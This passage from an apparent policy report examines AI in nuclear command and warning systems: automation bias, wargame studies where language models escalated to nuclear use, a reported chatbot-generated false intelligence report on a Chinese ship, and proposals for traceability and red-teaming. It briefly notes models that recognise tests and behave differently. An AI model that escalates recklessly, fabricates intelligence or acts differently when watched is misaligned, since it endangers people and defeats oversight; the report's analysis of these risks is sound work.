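Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry about practice, but it doesn't show that better AI leads to more mistakes overall. That depends on two numbers:

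uncaught errors = share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that people miss

The following figures are invented. In both cases the AI becomes ten times more accurate, and people trust it so much that they miss 80% of its errors.

| | Old AI: wrong 1 time in 10 | New AI: wrong 1 time in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers who used to miss 20% of errors | 20 uncaught per 1,000 outputs | 8 uncaught per 1,000 outputs |
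| Reviewers who used to miss 5% of errors | 5 uncaught per 1,000 outputs | 8 uncaught per 1,000 outputs |

The more accurate AI helps careless reviewers and harms careful ones. Making AI ten times more accurate can let more errors through only if people were already catching more than 90% of them. Otherwise, even if people stopped catching errors entirely, no more would get through than before. People in most offices probably don't catch that many. Nuclear warning may be an exception, because officers have caught every serious false alarm that has become public, so there is more vigilance to lose.

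The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Kahn and colleagues note that AI now often produces plausible but false output instead of failing obviously. An officer who has only caught obvious mistakes may have learned little that helps them spot convincing ones.

Supervisors could restore some practice at catching errors by planting them, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. But a false missile track planted in a live warning system would recreate the danger of the 1979 training tape. Crews would have to practice in a simulator, where they know that nothing is at stake.

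### Training, independent judgement and displayed uncertainty

Of the remedies, training has the most encouraging result. When the AI was wrong, the cadets did better than the public by about ten percentage points. Since the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, training may account for all of that gap or very little of it. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, at least as Kahn and colleagues measured it, so a course that teaches officers to doubt AI may do nothing to stop them from dismissing a true warning.

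Another common proposal is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Both aircraft tests already did this, so the 8.3% and 18.2% error rates occurred with the safeguard in place. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so their results don't show how much the safeguard helped. The safeguard would also be hard to use in a warning centre where officers see only the combined sensor data.

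Explaining an AI's recommendations has mixed effects. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced the soldiers' distrust and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it independently. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive will help when the AI is right but do harm when it is wrong.

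The aircraft tests also show how people respond to information about a system's reliability. Telling the public that an AI had been extensively tested made them less than two percentage points more likely to switch. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is a sensible response to a truthful label, but paying attention to labels also makes people easier to mislead with a false one. In the experiment, the label did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random.

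A label on the whole system is also much cruder than a score for each output, such as the confidence scores the Pentagon wants for missile alerts. These experiments don't show whether an officer would treat a score of 60% differently from one of 90%, or would still do so after a month of alerts.

All of these remedies depend on the person being able to see what needs checking. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, describes a "triage trap" in which software filters out the alternatives and shows a commander only one best target. Scepticism helps little here, because the commander has nothing to compare the target with. The article proposes that military doctrine require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or uncertainty, even if this takes longer. The aircraft tests couldn't measure the effect of such a rule, because participants always saw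 the aircraft and both possible answers.

### Language models in simulated crises

People who use a language model for advice might have to check a recommendation to threaten or attack another country. Researchers have studied what models recommend mainly by having them play national leaders.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

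In a more elaborate test, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

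GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A model that seems restrained when safety-tested in a slow scenario may therefore not be restrained in a fast one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that kept choosing restraint against an aggressive opponent would lose. The result is therefore better evidence of how well models pursue victory in a game that rewards nuclear threats than of what they would do in a world where a nuclear war has no winner. Payne had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since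 replaced all three models he tested.

### Results that change with the set-up

Two studies from August 2026 tested models as advisers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent couldn't retaliate, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models crisis scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Both studies, like Payne's, included GPT-5.2.

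| Study | Role | What the rules rewarded | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | Leader over many turns | Escalating further than the opponent | In 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Adviser on a single move | Launching, which always won | In 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser on a single decision | Nothing | In under 2% of answers |

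The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. Even so, whether the same model looks reckless or restrained depends mostly on what the researchers asked it to do.

Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, can also affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's game, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese left it at 37%. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

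Users can also take advantage of this sensitivity to reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's wargame with one small model. Adding fewer than 50 words telling it to consider de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result is useful, but it comes from one model and ten runs of each version. A lower score also doesn't always mean better advice, since a model that always recommended backing down would score very well.

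### From playing a leader to advising one

How a model behaves when it plays a leader is weak evidence of how it would influence one as an adviser, mainly because the game leaves out the person who would receive the advice. In Payne's simulation, a model's choice took effect at once, whereas an officer on a real staff might reject a recommendation, soften it or never pass it on. An aggressive recommendation might have little effect if officers distrust AI as much as the Israeli soldiers did, but even mild advice could matter a great deal if they trust it too much.

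Advisers also summarise reports, estimate what an adversary intends and decide which options to list. A model could do harm by leaving out a caveat, even if it never recommended an attack, and a score for escalation wouldn't detect the omission. Multiple-choice tests can also miss advice that isn't among the listed options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all their topics, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, as a human adviser might.

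Their benchmark does show one problem that would also affect advice. They asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asks once gets one fluent answer and no sign that asking again might have produced a different one. Staff could easily ask several times and compare the answers, but consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. Gemini was both the most consistent model on these questions and the most likely to choose nuclear use.

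The models also recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of their answers, much more often than they recommended nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest threats this readily could make threats seem normal. It is unknown whether this would influence a human reader. The researchers had no human answers to the same questions, so they can't say whether experts would threaten more or less often. They call for studies of people and models working together.

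### What nobody has tested

No published experiment has put real nuclear staff through a realistic crisis with AI that is sometimes wrong. The cadets were students working alone, and the Israeli soldiers were judging conventional strikes. The satellite operators in Ray and colleagues' small trial did related work, but with simulated data.

Some realistic exercises do include AI. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three members of a US Army brigade staff describe using AI throughout a training rotation in Louisiana. They produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, significantly faster than most brigades. This is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the staff caught.

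Researchers have also neglected errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The aircraft tests couldn't measure these errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In nuclear command, staff might miss a missile track that a filter has hidden or a warning that a summary has left out. Researchers have neglected teams as well. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could require staff to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, which would cause mistakes even if no individual were biased.

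A better experiment would give some warning crews AI support and others none, let the AI be right for weeks, and then introduce a few errors. Researchers would count both the real attacks that crews dismissed and the false ones they believed. Governments may have run such trials in secret. Even a good trial would need many errors. If crews caught all 20 errors in a trial, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, and they would have to catch about 35 in a row to show that they did better than the West Point cadets.

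## Can AI's part in a nuclear decision be traced and tested?

Even an officer who is good at catching AI's mistakes has to know where to look for them. If staff could trace each claim in a briefing to its source and see what AI had done to it, a leader could ask about the doubtful ones. Without this record, a government can't be sure it is keeping its promises about human control, and anyone estimating the risk of an accidental launch has to guess how often AI affects a warning.

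Records can show only that AI handled a piece of information. Finding out whether AI changed a decision requires comparing what people decide with and without it. The main proposals are an inventory of AI systems, labels on information, a duty to disclose AI use, channels that contain no AI, and exercises in which people try to make the system fail.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

The intelligence report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is a useful case to follow through these measures, because officials did eventually trace the error to AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarise what CNN's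 sources described:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public material and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report, then sent it up the chain of command.
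4. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Boarding teams got ready and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents, and stopped the operation.

The account depends on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has commented. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the cargo, or what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. The boarding wasn't a nuclear decision, but in a worse crisis a report that a rival was shipping nuclear parts could easily have ended up in a president's briefing.

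### An inventory of AI systems

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that governments need to better understand where and how their nuclear forces use AI. An inventory would list every AI tool in NC3 and in the systems that feed it, along with each tool's model version, the data it receives and the offices that get its output. Shanahan wants senior civilian and military leaders to see assessments that also map how AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely ways to the most dangerous.

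In the ship case, an inventory could have shown that analysts at this command had a chatbot with access to secret intelligence, and that nothing stopped its answers from going into formal reports. It would not have shown that this report was wrong, because an inventory lists tools, not the thousands of items that pass through them. It would be more useful once officials knew that the chatbot misread manifests, because they could then look up who else had used it and recheck their reports.

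Compiling the list would be hard. CNN's sources couldn't say whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". AI is also part of ordinary office software, where it ranks search results, translates documents and summarises long emails. If a search tool had put the most relevant cargo record on the fifth page of results, the analyst might not have thought of that as using AI. A supplier can also add AI features in a routine update, and the clerk who keeps the inventory may never hear about it.

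Secrecy would leave other gaps in the inventory, because agencies keep some programmes from nearly everyone, including the people who would compile it. These programmes are likely to matter a good deal in a nuclear crisis. The boundary of NC3 is also getting harder to draw. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all its services. An inventory of everything that feeds NC3 could eventually have to cover most of the armed forces.

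### Labels that stay with the information

A label applies to a single item. The label for the ship might have read, "A language model identified the cargo from intercepted messages and public records. No analyst has checked this against the manifest." A commander who saw that would probably have asked for that check before sending aircraft.

The difficulty is keeping the label in place while people summarise and retell the report. Suppose that everyone who rewrites a report keeps the label nine times in ten. After five handovers, it survives only 59% of the time. This also makes the absence of a label misleading. The chance that an unlabelled report drew on AI is:

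P(AI given no label) = a(1 − kⁿ) / (a(1 − kⁿ) + 1 − a)

Here a is the share of reports that drew on AI at the start, k is the chance that the label survives each handover, and n is the number of handovers. If half of all reports drew on AI, a reader at the end of this chain who sees no label should still put the chance that AI was involved at 29%, and a reader who assumes that no label means no AI would be worse off than one who did not know about labels.

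Software could do much better than people. If a program copied the label automatically and the label survived each handover 99% of the time, the figure would fall to about 5%. Camera makers and news organisations already attach digitally signed records of origin to photographs in a similar way. But the label is lost when someone retypes a sentence or reads it aloud, and officers assess missile warnings by talking to one another in conferences.

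A label may also point to a source that its reader isn't allowed to see. The chatbot's conclusion drew on signals intelligence, which agencies restrict because it can reveal whose messages they are reading. An adviser without the right clearance could learn from the label that AI had interpreted an intercept, but couldn't read the intercept itself. Someone with clearance would have to check it, which takes time and depends on that person being on duty.

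### Disclosure in nuclear options

Shanahan proposes a narrower rule as a minimum. US leaders would require "explicit disclosure of any use of GenAI" (generative AI, such as chatbots) in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This rule would be fairly easy to adopt and could start soon, since it applies to a limited set of documents and needs no new technology. It would also make a named author responsible for the disclosure.

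However, authors can disclose only what they know. Suppose a planner had used the ship report while drafting options for a president. Because the report looked like any other, the planner could have declared in good faith that the assessment involved no generative AI. The rule therefore depends on earlier documents in the chain being labeled. It also doesn't cover image classifiers or missile-track filters, which aren't generative but could add a false launcher or missile to the same document.

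Leaders would soon learn very little from a simple yes-or-no disclosure of AI use. According to Hindustan Times, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memo aimed to give AI models to three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels". If that happens, almost every assessment will carry the disclosure and readers will stop noticing it. On the ship report, "AI-assisted" could have meant that AI laid out the page or that it identified the cargo, and it did both. A disclosure would be more useful if it included what the AI did, who checked the result and what they checked it against.

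Analysts may also hide their use of AI if they expect readers to discount anything AI helped to write. A commander who wants honest disclosures has to avoid punishing people for making them.

In a fast crisis, even full disclosure of AI's role might not help. Shanahan warns that there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence behind nuclear recommendations. A president with ten minutes to decide can't do much with a note that AI wrote part of a briefing. Staff would have to do most of the questioning earlier and give the president only claims that had passed a check.

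### Channels that contain no AI

An independent channel is a way to learn about an event without relying on a trained model. It could be a radar reading that goes straight to an officer's screen, an analyst who works from the original documents, or a phone call to the other government. Such a channel is especially useful because it can expose an error even if nobody knows AI was involved.

In the ship case, an analyst who hadn't seen the report could have read the manifest and the intercepts and written down what they showed. The closer look that stopped the operation was apparently a late version of this check. Smugglers can falsify a manifest, so the analyst's check wouldn't have fully settled the matter, but it would have shown that the intelligence didn't support the chatbot's conclusion.

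Such a channel can lose its independence without anyone intending it. The second analyst might consult the same chatbot, or read an AI translation of the intercepts. One way to check is to switch off the AI for a day during an exercise and see which information still arrives. Keeping the channel working also costs money, because people need practice to keep their skills.

Commanders may skip an optional check when they are in a hurry, so important checks should be required. The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional step in American targeting that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Central Command used it before the 2026 strikes on Iran, though one former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

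Officers would have no time to set up an independent channel during a missile attack, so they could use one only if it was already in place, as it was in 1979. Such a channel is also much better at settling facts than intentions. Radar can show that no missile is in the air, but no sensor can rule out that a rival's leader plans to launch one tomorrow.

### Exercises and red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. A red team could plant a forged cargo record in an exercise and follow it. If the forgery reached a commander as a finding about nuclear parts, the team would know which people and programs had let it through. The team could also measure how long it takes to trace the finding back to the forged record. A two-hour trace would help in a slow crisis but would take too long after a missile warning.

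Exercises can also show whether AI changed a decision, which labels cannot do. Researchers would give some staffs a briefing with the AI's contribution and other staffs the same briefing without it, then compare their recommendations. If 30% of staffs would recommend a higher alert level without the AI and 50% would do so with it, researchers would need about 93 staffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There are far fewer experienced nuclear staffs than that, so a real exercise could miss even a large effect.

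Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because they can't reproduce all of NC3. Red teams are also limited, because they find only the weaknesses they think to look for. The red-teaming proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo covers only known attacks, and the memo warns that the opacity of large models can let an adversary's tampering spread unnoticed. If a red team gets a forgery through, it has proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the team may have chosen the wrong forgery.

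### What limits the tests themselves

Testers have very few real cases to use, and mistakes often stay secret. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before. If the military kept the original question, the documents and the chatbot's answer for each error, testers could repeat the case with every new model. But a model that handles the old cases well may still make new mistakes, especially if its developers trained it on those cases.

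Suppliers also change their models after approval. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Donald Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If contracts enforce it, this order addresses the problem of unannounced updates. But Trump also wants the most advanced models available "without delay". If a full test takes four months and a better model arrives every three months, commanders will always have to choose between a fully tested model and the best one.

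Another difficulty is that nobody can fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with missiles under a 1987 treaty, when inspectors measured the neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Any trained expert could check the reading. AI has no equivalent, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that attempts to translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand haven't yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

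This matters less when the answer can be checked. Officials didn't need to understand the chatbot to see that it was wrong about the cargo. If it had estimated a 70% chance that China was preparing for war, they would have had no manifest to check that estimate against. A record of the model's inputs would show what evidence it had received, but not whether it had weighed that evidence sensibly.

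Anthropic has found that its models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, found that several properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### What US rules require

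American rules on listing AI uses are generally clearest for the agencies furthest from nuclear weapons. M-25-21, guidance from the White House budget office, requires civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year and test high-impact ones before deployment. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to make this list. The guidance also excludes national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control, weapons and intelligence work, so it doesn't cover NC3.

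National security agencies used to have their own rules for AI. The framework accompanying Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, required them to list their high-impact uses of AI every year, including those inside national security systems. It also restricted intelligence analysis produced by AI alone and barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11.

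Trump ordered replacements. A policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, along with a classified annex. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. The new policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The reporting requirements could amount to an inventory, but Trump didn't explicitly order one or require officials to publish the policy. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes NSPM-11 as a directive to speed up AI adoption that also revokes some of Biden's restrictions.

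In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress added requirements beyond the assessments of Pentagon models under section 1533. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for several of the act's provisions, points to two. Section 1513 creates a security framework that covers tampering and incident reporting. Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, keep testing it, and document its limitations and where its data came from.

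| Where the AI is | Main requirements | What could escape them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian agency | Yearly list, and tests of high-impact uses | National security systems |
| Missile warning or nuclear command | Policy and test methods ordered in NSPM-11, and section 1533 | Tools with fewer than 500 users a year |
| Intelligence agency | NSPM-11 policy and section 6602 | A new use of a model that the agency already tracks |
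| Pentagon office software | Section 1533 | The civilian list, and possibly the NSPM-11 policy |

The last row is uncertain because the legal definition of a national security system excludes some routine administrative software. An office chatbot could fall outside that definition, and the Pentagon is exempt from the civilian list. An analyst could still use the chatbot to polish a paragraph that later reached a nuclear planner.

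After the ship story became public, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the reported AI failures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand for standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none can rule out human error. The request for access is more practical, because inspectors with every agency's records could trace the ship report through each handover and find out why nobody stopped it sooner.

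None of the requirements in the table would make an analyst tell readers that AI helped write a particular report. The geospatial agency uses a standard disclosure to tell readers this about its own products. The Maritime Executive reports that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets.
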